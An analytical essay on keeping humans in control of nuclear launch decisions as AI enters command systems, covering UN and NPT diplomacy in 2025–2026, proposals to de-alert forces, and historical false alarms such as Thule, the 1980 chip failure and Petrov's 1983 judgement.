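Diplomats have paid growing attention to military AI since 2023, according to SIPRI. In 2025 Mexico proposed a common standard for nuclear command, and on 1 December the UN General Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. In the resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asked them to tell other states voluntarily how they carry out these policies.

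The resolution is not legally binding, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered also for Britain and the United States, objected that the text gave too little weight to the potential benefits of AI. The three governments then repeated their August 2022 pledge. RSIS reports that Russia thought the nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter among themselves first. Pakistan complained that the text left out the nuclear risks AI poses outside command systems and ignored differences in how states run those systems and what they disclose.

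Some countries without nuclear weapons also had doubts. In the UN's automatic transcript of the *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Japan said it had abstained because the text needed a better balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour but said the text did not address what human control requires for nuclear weapons in particular, and could have covered more fully how AI might help prevent nuclear war. Egypt also voted in favour, but regretted that Mexico had given up much of its original ambition without winning over the nuclear-armed states.

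The complaint about benefits is partly fair. The Assembly mentioned AI's uses in verifying disarmament and reducing risk, but not in early warning. Yet it asked for human control over warning systems, not for AI to be kept out of them. Britain, France and the United States say they already maintain something close to this. RSIS suggests that the nuclear-armed states wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct. The American position on a companion resolution about military AI supports this explanation. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States saw in that resolution the beginnings of "a global governance regime". The three governments seem to accept the principle of human control but not the Assembly's right to define it.

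### What changed in 2026

The next attempt came at the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which met in New York in April and May 2026. The 1968 treaty recognises the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain as nuclear-armed states. According to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two*, many delegations supported an early draft that called for human control over nuclear weapons at all times, and several wanted it to refer specifically to decisions on nuclear use.

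Russia called the reference to human control unnecessary, and the drafters removed it. The second revision called for the "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control", while the third mentioned only discussions of the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies (Elbahtimy, *One Day To Go*). Sethi and Samudra (2026), in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to keep human responsibility for nuclear use as a bargaining chip. That goes further than the evidence on this passage, since InDepthNews reported that only Russia had opposed it in the earlier drafts.

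Keeping the passage would have had no effect. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, mainly because the United States and Iran could not agree on a paragraph about Iran. The next review conference will meet in 2031.

American policy on human control changed little. In March, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, told senators that he did not plan a new Nuclear Posture Review and thought the 2018 review sufficient, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*. That left it unclear whether the promise in the 2022 review still stood, until the administration reaffirmed it in its May 2026 report. In August, officials previewed new guidance on how the United States might use its nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association (2026) says it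 puts more emphasis on tactical weapons and limited options. If the guidance gives the president more options to compare in the same few minutes, demand for machine advice will probably grow.

In July 2026, the Arms Control Association found no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put the human-control principle into practice. The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September, but it is unclear whether it will cover nuclear command. On 19 October, India told a UN committee that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026).

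At a meeting in December, the 75 parties to a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control, and their warning about AI covered early-warning systems. The nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

### Do the pledges cover warning and advice?

Software could report with high confidence that an attack is incoming, write the president's briefing, narrow the war plans to three and recommend one. If the president accepted the recommendation and officers transmitted the order, the process would satisfy the Biden–Xi statement, because a person made the decision. It would also satisfy the principle in section 1638, because people acted to carry the decision out. Neither text limits how much a machine may do before the president chooses.

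The pledge that Britain, France and the United States made in August 2022 is stronger because it covers actions critical to "informing" the decision. The rating and the briefing are surely both critical, since without the rating there would be no emergency conference, and without the briefing the president would know almost nothing. On that reading a person must take part in each, but the pledge does not define taking part. An officer who examines the sensor readings and reaches her own view is involved, and so is one who presses a key to forward the machine's rating. Any of the three governments could choose either arrangement and claim to keep its promise.

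The pledge would be impossible to meet if read literally, because satellites detect rocket engines without human help and nobody proposes to replace them with people. It must therefore allow some critical steps to run automatically, as long as someone can check the result. The Arms Control Association finds no agreed definitions or guidelines for identifying these steps.

The American wording of May 2026 may be slightly looser than the wording of 2022. The 2022 posture review promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The 2026 report promises one "in all cases" for informing and executing them, but does not mention critical actions. Taken literally, the newer wording could allow for only one person somewhere in the preparation of the advice. The drafters may only have shortened a familiar sentence, and nothing public suggests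 that they meant to change the policy.

Some of the information a president relies on comes from outside nuclear command. The Arms Control Association expects AI to spread over the next decade through conventional military and intelligence networks, many of which supply data to the nuclear system. Software that the military bought to track tanks might report that an adversary was moving its mobile missiles. If that report persuaded the president that an attack was imminent, a program that nobody had treated as part of the nuclear system could help start a nuclear war.

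A narrower promise would be easier to apply. A government could commit to having an officer set the level of confidence after seeing the underlying sensor data, and to telling the president which parts of the briefing a machine produced. These rules would still allow software to sort data and find faults. However, following them would not show whether officers under pressure question the machine's output or succumb to automation bias.

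### Could another state check?

Other states have almost no way to verify any of these promises. When the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that some senior American officials still doubted the result, and argues that progress in AI is unlikely to leave a comparable trace. A command post whose software only displays data can look identical from outside to one whose software can issue an order. Engineers could also replace a program soon after inspectors had left. A state that let inspectors read its code would show a possible enemy how to deceive or disable it.

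Perimeter is a discouraging precedent because American intelligence watched a full test of it without recognising what it was. Even an inspector in the bunker could have counted the officers without learning whether they were free to refuse.

The best reply is that a promise can guide a state's own engineers and officers even if no foreigner can check it. If the rule is that no weapon is launched without a human order, engineers can require that the transmitter stay locked until a person enters a code. Testers can then try to make the transmitter send an order without the code. Instructors can run exercises in which the machine's advice is wrong and see whether the commander rejects it. In the United States, members of Congress can ask the Pentagon how it complies with section 1638.

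Leaders also have their own reasons to keep the promise of human control. A ruler who lets a machine launch weapons gives up power over the most important decision he could make. China's white paper defends human control as a way to prevent unauthorised actions, and any government wants to prevent those whatever its rivals do. This makes the promise easier to keep than a limit on missile numbers, which each side may gain by breaking.

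These reasons weaken when leaders fear that a first strike will kill them. That fear led the Soviet government to build Perimeter, and a promise that nobody can verify would do little to ease it. A government that suspects its rival of automating in secret may automate too.

States could still make their promises specific enough that others could tell if they broke them. In the voluntary reports the Assembly has requested, "without prejudice to national security", a government could state publicly who rates a warning and what that person sees. The report would prove nothing when it appeared, but if a leaked document or an accident investigation later showed that software had been setting the rating by itself, other governments would know the report was false. The same evidence could not contradict a promise that people play a "decisive role", because that phrase doesn't specify which tasks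 people must do.

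## The case for removing the need to decide in minutes

Bruce Blair and other critics of the American posture want to remove the need to judge a warning before the warheads land. They argue that if neither a president nor a machine can decide well in a few minutes, the government should change the weapons, plans and procedures that impose the deadline. Supporters of automatic retaliation and supporters of machine advice both look instead for a better way to make that judgement in time.

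Blair (2020), in *Loose cannons*, drew partly on his own service in a missile crew, which practised launching on warning so often that it could fire scores of missiles by reflex within one or two minutes of an order. He thought the procedure turned everyone in the chain of command, including the president, into "virtual automatons". Ronald Reagan was appalled at having six minutes to decide, and Barack Obama thought it crazy to demand such a decision on incomplete information. If Blair was right, a promise to keep a human in the loop does little to ensure that anyone exercises judgement.

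William Perry, secretary of defence under Bill Clinton, and the arms control analyst Tom Collina reached similar conclusions in their 2020 book *The Button*. They argue that the United States has prepared for the wrong danger, because a president is more likely to blunder into nuclear war than to face a surprise Russian attack.

### Luck and overconfidence

The United States has kept missiles ready to launch for more than half a century without firing one by mistake. Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist at Sciences Po in Paris, disputes that this record shows the system works. In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), he argued that overconfidence in the control of nuclear weapons is itself dangerous, and examined why people had failed to learn from past crises. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020), he defined nuclear luck, which he said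 scholars had neglected although political and military leaders had long acknowledged it.

Roughly, a crisis ends well by luck when it does so for reasons that nobody controlled. Suppose a false warning arrives while the president is out of reach, and officers find the fault before anyone can get through to him. The country survives, but an official would be wrong to count the episode as a success for the system.

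Former defence secretaries have disagreed about how much luck mattered. Joseph Hatfield, an officer writing in Armed Forces Journal, contrasts Robert McNamara, who said that both sides "lucked out" in the Cuban missile crisis, with Donald Rumsfeld, who credited resolve and courage for victory in the Cold War. Nobody can measure how much each contributed. The reformers need to claim only that luck may have produced the record, because such a record is not proof that leaders judge warnings well. But the warning about overconfidence applies to the reformers' own plans too, because nobody has tested a slower posture in a nuclear crisis either.

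### Waiting for an explosion

The simplest remedy is for a government to stop preparing to launch on warning and instead retaliate only after a nuclear explosion. This changes its plans but not its weapons. The Canadian Pugwash Group, part of an international movement of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, published a proposal for the United States and Russia to change only this feature of their posture.

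The deadline at minute 17 in Blair's timeline would then disappear. The president, his successors and his advisers could spend the half hour evacuating while officers gathered information. If the warning were false, no warhead would land. Blair thought the decision could eventually take days, weeks or longer.

This remedy does not protect the command system. American submarines can survive at sea for months, but Blair expected the network that carries their orders to collapse within minutes or hours of a first strike. A president who knows this still has a reason to act early. Blair therefore wanted to put the network ahead of every other defence programme and to raise annual spending on it from about $4 billion to perhaps $8 billion or more. The money would pay for cheap replacement satellites and for command posts that could survive as long as the submarines.

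Without those repairs, a government that chose to wait might gain time to decide but have to let generals order a launch, as American presidents did during the Cold War. One former deputy head of Strategic Air Command told Blair that he could have ordered an all-out attack. Clinton and Perry withdrew this authority around 1993, but Blair expected the question of delegation to return as tension with Russia grew.

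### Slower missiles and fewer silos

A president can reverse a policy in the middle of a crisis, but taking missiles off alert ("de-alerting") puts a physical delay between the order and the launch. In *From Nuclear Deterrence to Mutual Safety*, Nunn and Blair (1997) proposed that the United States and Russia remove the warheads from their missiles in a way each side could verify. Boris Yeltsin had just announced a similar step in Paris, but his spokesmen contradicted him and he soon took it back.

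*The End of Nuclear Warfighting* (Blair, Sleight and Foley, 2018) sets out a fuller plan. Missile submarines would need 24 to 72 hours to prepare for a launch instead of minutes, according to a fact sheet by Global Zero, the disarmament group Blair co-founded. The United States would also take its Minuteman missiles off alert, retire them over ten years and cancel their replacement. No president could then respond to a half-hour warning by launching those forces immediately. A president who ordered preparations by mistake would have at least a day to call them off.

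De-alerting delays the launch of weapons but does not eliminate them, and each side must be able to confirm that the other's delay is real. Inspectors can check missiles in a silo, but checking a submarine's missiles at sea reveals its position. New START, the last treaty under which American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile bases, has expired.

How much time retiring the silos would add depends on why the decision became so hurried. In a lecture published by the Program on Science and Global Security (2023) at Princeton University, Frank von Hippel traced launch on warning to the late 1970s, when the Pentagon concluded that Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to destroy many Minuteman silos. On that account, retiring the silos would remove the need to hurry. Blair dated the procedure to the 1960s and thought planners originally wanted to launch before an attack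 could disable the command system. If Blair was right, a president without silo-based missiles would lose less by waiting but could still fear that an attack would cut him off from his submarines.

### A second person's consent

In *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, Brown and Lewis propose judging such measures by how much time they give the president to decide. By that standard, requiring another person's consent achieves nothing after a warning. Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter proposed in 2018 that any nuclear launch require the agreement of the next two people in the line of succession, normally the vice president and the Speaker of the House. If the war room could not reach other officials, authority could revert to the president alone. The rule would restrain a president who gave the order in anger or while mentally ill. But in an apparent attack, three people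 would have to agree in the minutes that one person has now, which is why Blair thought consent could not fix launch on warning.

A second person might still catch a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two people would approve a launch on a convincing false warning half the time. If they judge independently, both will approve it a quarter of the time. But they hear the same briefing about the same sensor readings, so whatever misleads one will probably mislead the other. If they always agree, the chance that both approve is still a half. With a day to decide, the second person could look for evidence that the first had not seen.

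Blair therefore wanted these checks for a first strike, when nobody has attacked and there is usually time for them. A small group of congressional leaders would vote on the proposal, the secretary of defence would confirm that it served national security, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. The order would pass through senior officials and commanders who could stop it, instead of going straight to the crews.

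Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar at Harvard, objects to giving one person power over nuclear weapons, however long that person has to decide. She made this case at a conference on the legality of presidential first use (Scarry, 2017, *In the United States, Just 1 Person Has the Power to Kill*). Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014) sets out her constitutional argument. Article I gives Congress the power to declare war, but Congress has not formally declared war since the invention of atomic weapons. Scarry concludes that the weapons have undermined the separation of powers. She also holds that the Second Amendment right to bear arms gives all adult citizens a share of responsibility for using the country's arsenal. The reviewer in Issues in Science and Technology's *Bomb Control* found this claim less convincing.

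If Congress had to debate every war before it began, a president could not order a quick first strike. How her argument applies to a reported attack is less clear because, according to the same review, Congress has let the president react promptly to emergencies. Defenders of the president's sole authority also argue that dividing it could leave an enemy unsure who controls the weapons and tempt that enemy to attack during the confusion.

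### Clifford Johnson's lawsuits

Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, had taken a similar constitutional argument to court thirty years earlier. In August 1985 the RISKS Forum (1985), an electronic newsletter on computer hazards, carried his article "Can a Computer Declare War?" He was then suing Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's secretary of defence, to have launch on warning declared unconstitutional. His complaint covered any procedure for launching retaliatory missiles on an electronic warning before anyone had conclusively confirmed that hostilities had begun.

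His lawyer, Claudia Brisson, argued to the Ninth Circuit (1985), the federal appeals court in San Francisco, that a launch on warning would start a war before Congress could declare one. She also argued that it would delegate to a computer the discretion that the Constitution gives the president as commander in chief. She said Congress could fix the first problem by approving the policy, but not the second. To show that a mistake was possible, she cited a Senate report of 3,703 routine conferences held over eighteen months about signals from the warning system.

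John Penrose, for the government, told the Ninth Circuit that the issue was whether courts should rule on launch on warning at all, not whether it was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the 1857 ruling that denied citizenship to Black Americans. He said that military affairs belonged to the president and Congress, that Congress approved the capability by funding it, and that judges had no workable standard to apply. When he described a nuclear launch as limited in time, a judge replied that it would be "very limited in time for everyone". But one judge suggested that the ability to respond might deter an attack.

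The district court dismissed the suit in 1984 because it raised political issues that courts were not competent to decide. The appeals court upheld the dismissal in November 1985, but because there was no evidence that the government had officially adopted the policy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985). Such evidence was hard to get. Blair recalled that Weinberger confiscated a report he had written on the subject for a congressional office and defied Congress's demand to return it.

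A later suit alleging that launch on warning was being implemented reached the same court in 1988. No court ruled in Johnson's favour. His claim about computers had a factual problem, because the American procedure requires an order from the president. The claim is stronger if Blair was right that the procedure leaves the president almost no room to refuse, but the 1985 ruling did not settle that.

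### Renouncing first use

A promise never to use nuclear weapons first gives a president no more time to decide after a warning, because a president who launches on a false alarm believes he is retaliating. The promise could help earlier in a crisis if a rival believed it, because the rival would have less reason to ready its missiles or fire them early for fear of an American first strike. Readying missiles makes the next warning the United States receives look more convincing.

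Blair wanted to back the promise not to use nuclear weapons first by ending all planning and training for a first strike. He discussed two bills in Congress, one that would have made the promise American policy and another that would have required Congress to approve any first use. Lawyers disagree about whether either could bind a president. In 2020 Russia and China were the only nuclear-armed states that had promised each other not to strike first.

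Many strategists think giving up an option shows weakness. Former defence secretary James Mattis liked the maxim "Never tell the enemy what you are not going to do." Blair replied that a military crisis calls for reassurance, and that conventional weapons can now do almost anything nuclear weapons can. The government has not accepted his argument. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which Elbridge Colby called sufficient in March 2026, left open a nuclear response to a catastrophic cyberattack.

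### The case for keeping the option to launch

If the United States gave up prompt launch, an enemy could not see the change from outside, so it could never be sure that the missile silos would still be full when its warheads arrived. Defenders of prompt launch argue that a vulnerable force invites attack, but that argument depends on the enemy knowing that the United States would wait.

The temptation also depends on how many warheads each silo holds. The United States has about 400 Minuteman missiles with one warhead each. If an attacker needs two warheads to destroy one silo, it would use 800 warheads to destroy 400 and still face the submarines. If each missile carried three warheads, the same 800 would destroy 1,200, so the attacker would gain more by striking and the president would lose more by waiting.

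In October 2023 a commission of twelve experts chosen by congressional leaders recommended a stronger force to meet the threat from Russia and China. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commission on the U.S. Strategic Posture* (2024), the commission wanted several warheads on each new Sentinel missile, which would increase the pressure to launch early. It also wanted the government to study putting some of these missiles on roads and to plan for continuous bomber patrols. Those two measures would make waiting easier, because mobile missiles are hard to find and bombers can take off on a warning and turn back if it proves false. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Posture Commission Report Calls for Broad Nuclear Buildup* notes that American attempts to deploy mobile missiles failed, and that bombers have been off alert since 1991. Lynn Rusten of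 NTI called the commission's recommendations costly and potentially destabilising.

Another objection is that countries might race to put their missiles back on alert. The 2018 review rejected de-alerting partly for this reason. Suppose two countries each need 24 hours to remount their warheads. If one starts six hours before the other, it has six hours in which only it can fire. But firing first would not prevent retaliation if the other side had submarines hidden at sea, even if they took days to prepare. De-alerting is therefore much safer for a country with such submarines than for one that relies on silos. The race could still frighten both governments, even if neither could win it. Blair himself warned that raising readiness in a crisis can look like preparation for a first strike.

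Defenders also say that having the option to launch on warning does not oblige a president to use it. In guidance issued in 2013 and still in force in 2020, Obama told the Pentagon to rely less on launch on warning but to keep it available. General Lee Butler, a former head of American strategic forces, said that in practice the system was "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch". According to Blair, people who play the president in exercises still complain that the procedure pushes them into deciding too early. Exercises cannot show what a real president would do, but they do show that waiting can be hard even when it is allowed.

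The option to launch on warning may be losing its value in any case. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in November 2023, a speaker said that Russia and China were developing weapons designed to avoid American early warning. If such weapons went undetected, a president would have no warning to act on. Launch on warning would still matter in a mass attack by ordinary long-range missiles.

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, saw an advantage in this haste. According to Blair, it argued in a 2019 study that Russia would be less confident of controlling a nuclear war if a rushed president might respond with a much larger attack. Jimmy Carter reportedly ordered a massive reply to a limited Soviet strike in an exercise. The study may be right that this possibility would worry Moscow. But a false alarm could rush a president into the same overreaction,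 and the larger attack would then start the war.

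## What false alarms show about human judgement

Every proposal for handling nuclear decisions relies on assumptions about how people behave when a warning of attack arrives. No real attack has tested these assumptions, but false alarms have tested some of them, because each time officers had to decide whether to trust a machine's mistaken warning. No false alarm has led to a nuclear launch so far, though analysts disagree about how much credit the officers deserve.

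### How often the machines are wrong

The best public count of false alarms is in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two American senators who investigated the warning system after two false alarms in June 1980. The report describes three levels of conference call. In a missile display conference, duty officers at four command posts compare their data. A threat assessment conference adds more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and starts the first protective measures. A missile attack conference adds the president.

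Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine display conferences, a figure Clifford Johnson's lawyer later cited in court. They held another 147, nearly two a week, about detections that might have threatened North America. Four alarms led to a threat assessment conference. By the time of the senators' report, no alarm had ever led to a missile attack conference.

False alarms are common partly because the satellites have to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, so they also pick up other sources of heat. Computers and communications equipment also produced false data, perhaps two or three times a year according to NORAD, although nobody kept records of this before June 1980.

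Two of the four threat assessment conferences concerned real objects. On 3 October 1979 a falling rocket body appeared on a coastal radar as a missile fired from a submarine. The Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, at four in the morning. He said the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). On 15 March 1980 Soviet submarine crews fired four missiles in training. Odom noted in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) that the area one of them might hit included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

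The other two conferences, in November 1979 and June 1980, are among the five best-known false alarms.

| Date | What the machine showed | What it really was | How long it lasted | How far the alert went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 October 1960 | Missiles coming over the Arctic | The moon | Unclear | Disputed |
| 9 November 1979 | A mass Soviet attack | Test data | About 6 minutes | Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off |
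| 3 June 1980 | 2 missiles, then 200, then 2,020 | A faulty chip | 32 minutes | Bomber crews started their engines; one command aircraft took off |
| 26 September 1983 | One American missile, then several | A satellite signal that software misread | Minutes | The alarm probably reached the Soviet General Staff |
| 25 January 1995 | A large rocket rising from northern Norway | A research rocket | Unclear | Disputed |

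### The moon over Greenland

The radar at Thule in Greenland had been in service for less than a week when it reported a possible missile attack. It had detected its own signals bouncing off the moon. The Air Force had specified in 1957 that the radar network must reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects (Ray, *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*), but this did not cover signals reflected by the moon. Thule also lacked the tracking radar meant to weed out false alarms, because its construction began only that month.

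Popular accounts are dramatic. Wright's *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015) says the signals indicated a massive attack with 99.9 per cent certainty, and Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes bombers waiting on the runways for orders. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* says NORAD went to its highest alert level.

In the once-secret official history, *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues give a much calmer account. They write that the system predicted no points of impact and that both NORAD and Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, treated the alarm as false. They had access to classified records, so their account is the better evidence of what the headquarters concluded, though it does not rule out some anxious minutes at the airbases.

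### Test data and a faulty chip

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), staff were testing software that simulated an attack, and its data got into the live display by a route that NORAD could never reproduce. The usual explanation, which the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats, is that a technician put a training tape into the wrong computer. The Archive calls this a distortion. Before the false alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for software tests but did not get the money. It later built a separate test centre, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System*.

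Data from other sensors ended the alarm. Officers contacted the radar sites, which had detected no missiles, and after about six minutes the satellites had not confirmed an attack either.

The best-known story about that night comes from Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA. He wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing.

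Gates heard the story from Brzezinski. It is hard to reconcile with what NORAD told Senator Hart. NORAD said its officers had thought the warning very probably false almost from the start. The hour and missile numbers in the story also resemble those of 3 June 1980, when an alarm began at 2:26 a.m. and showed 200 and later 2,020 missiles. Gates or Brzezinski may have confused the dates.

The cause of the 1980 alarm is better understood. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts test messages to show that the lines were working. These had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A failing 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. The faulty equipment handled only outgoing messages, so NORAD's own screens showed nothing unusual.

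Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, then more 18 seconds later. The duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers at any sign of attack, and in less than two minutes he ordered the crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, adds that the Pentagon's display later showed 220 land-based missiles, all supposedly already landed.

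Hart and Goldwater found that the officers at every command post concluded within minutes that the data were false. They had noticed that the sensors were detecting nothing, that the numbers did not change as they would in an attack, and that different posts were seeing different attacks.

The alert kept growing anyway. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the rules for such a conference required Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post for take-off. The aircraft took off after NORAD had confirmed that nobody was attacking.

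Three days later the fault recurred while NORAD was running the same equipment to look for it. Software that engineers had just installed to catch the error did not identify it immediately, and the bomber crews started their engines again. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that this time officers handled the alarm without a threat assessment conference.

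Brown told Carter that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers, though not in the people watching them. He also worried that officers who had seen so many false alarms might ignore a real one.

### Stanislav Petrov and the Soviet satellites

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The computer reported an American missile launch and, a few minutes later, several more. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but could not see a launch in the satellite images. Petrov told his superiors that he judged the alarm false.

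In the common account, this prevented a nuclear war. NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* says that Petrov had a gut feeling and paused "despite protocol and pressure to act quickly". Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* says that the Russians would almost certainly have retaliated against an American attack, and credits Petrov's poise and restraint. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) stresses how tense the period was, with the United States about to station new missiles in Europe.

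Podvig has since argued that people exaggerate the danger. Petrov did not control any missiles, and he was not the only person who could stop the alarm. His centre reported to the General Staff through the early-warning army and then the Air Defence Forces. The computer had probably sent the alarm to the General Staff automatically, and alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly. If everyone there had believed this one, they and the political leaders would at most have issued the preliminary command, which was not a launch order. They would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and none would have come. Chatham House likewise describes the preliminary command as the step that Petrov's report may have averted.

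Podvig's argument is convincing about what Soviet procedure required. What frightened leaders would have done is less certain, because the system could technically have launched on warning and the surviving record is, as he acknowledges, fragmentary. Petrov deserves credit either way. He reported the alarm as false even though the computer had passed every check, and he could not know how his superiors would react if he was wrong.

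Petrov gave several reasons for his decision. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely even at a tense time, he expected a real one to involve far more missiles, and he knew the satellite system was new and unreliable. A commission later found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

Other Soviet false alarms show how much depended on people knowing their equipment. On 13 January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran its computer in training mode to demonstrate it to a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. The computer simulated a Chinese attack, which set off an alarm that reached the General Staff. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles would have landed.

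In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, because the rest recognised the order as a mistake. This was fortunate, but it might have worried commanders who needed the centres to obey a genuine order.

### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from northern Norway towards the North Pole to study the upper atmosphere. It rose to about 1,500 kilometres, within view of a Russian warning radar on the Kola peninsula, and by all indications the warning system raised an alarm. Norway had announced the launch beforehand, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators. The rocket was also much larger than any previously launched from the site.

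President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear suitcase", the terminal through which Russian leaders confer and authorise a launch. His claim made the incident famous as the only time a leader activated such a terminal in response to an alarm. Podvig doubts that Yeltsin used it. No knowledgeable and disinterested source has confirmed the claim, and some evidence suggests that officials only demonstrated the terminal to him the day after the launch. Even if he did use it, standard procedure would have allowed him to issue only the preliminary command, and no account claims that he did.

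It is unclear who first recognised the rocket as harmless, or how. The clearest lesson is about procedure, because Norway had given Moscow the necessary warning but the Russian system failed to pass it on to the operators, who had to interpret an unfamiliar rocket without it. Norway has since changed how it notifies other countries of launches.

### Did the safeguards work?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980 and that "the total system worked properly", because people had corrected the machine's error. Brown similarly told Carter that "human safeguards" left no chance of an irreversible step.

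Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, drew nearly the opposite conclusion in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. He treated the alarms as "normal accidents", failures that are bound to happen eventually in systems too complex for anyone to foresee how their parts will interact. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he thought officials blamed a cheap chip or a careless technician to avoid admitting that they had designed parts of the system badly. They then took each harmless ending as proof that the system was foolproof. He also thought the same alarms could have been much more dangerous during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test.

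Such a coincidence was quite possible, because the Soviet training launches of March 1980 took place only eleven weeks before the chip failed. If the two events had happened together, the satellites would have detected real submarine missiles while the screens at Strategic Air Command showed 200 of them. The officers would have lost their best reason for dismissing the alarm, which was that the sensors had detected nothing. They would still have had the erratic numbers and the differences between the displays as evidence of a false alarm, and might well have reached the right answer more slowly.

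In 1979 and 1980, the main safeguard was checking the warnings against other sensors, which an officer or even a computer can do by following a rule. Judgement mattered more in 1960, because Thule had no tracking radar to consult, and in 1983, because the Soviet ground radars could not have detected missiles until several minutes after the satellites did.

The alarms show that people can recognise a false alarm, but not that they would recognise a real attack. An officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would have been right every time, because there has never been an attack. Hart and Goldwater noticed an "air of confusion" after the officers had decided that the data were false, and asked whether the officers could have coped with a real attack that began with stray data.

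The record also does not rule out a substantial chance of disaster. Suppose each serious false alarm has the same chance of leading to a launch. None of the four threat assessment conferences led to one, but four cases are enough to exclude, with 95 per cent confidence, only a chance above about 53 per cent per alarm. If all 147 possible threats count, the limit falls to about 2 per cent, but most of those were too minor to be good evidence about a grave one. Hart and Goldwater may be right that the true figure was close to zero, but their evidence cannot establish it, and it comes entirely from a period without a direct military crisis between the two countries. False warnings did occur during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but for many years hardly anyone outside the military knew about them.

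A false alarm on one side could also lead the other to raise its alert. In June 1980 journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see American crews going on alert, raise their own alert, and so confirm American fears. A Pentagon official could only say that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had already written to Carter that the November 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The American government replied that parts of his message were "inaccurate and unacceptable".

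### How likely an attack is after an alarm

An officer who sees an alarm needs to know how likely it is that an attack is really under way. This is not the same as the accuracy of the sensor. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, connects the two. If *p* is the chance of an attack before the alarm, *d* the chance that the sensor detects a real attack, and *f* the chance that it raises an alarm when there is none, then the chance of an attack after an alarm is

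*p* × *d* / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

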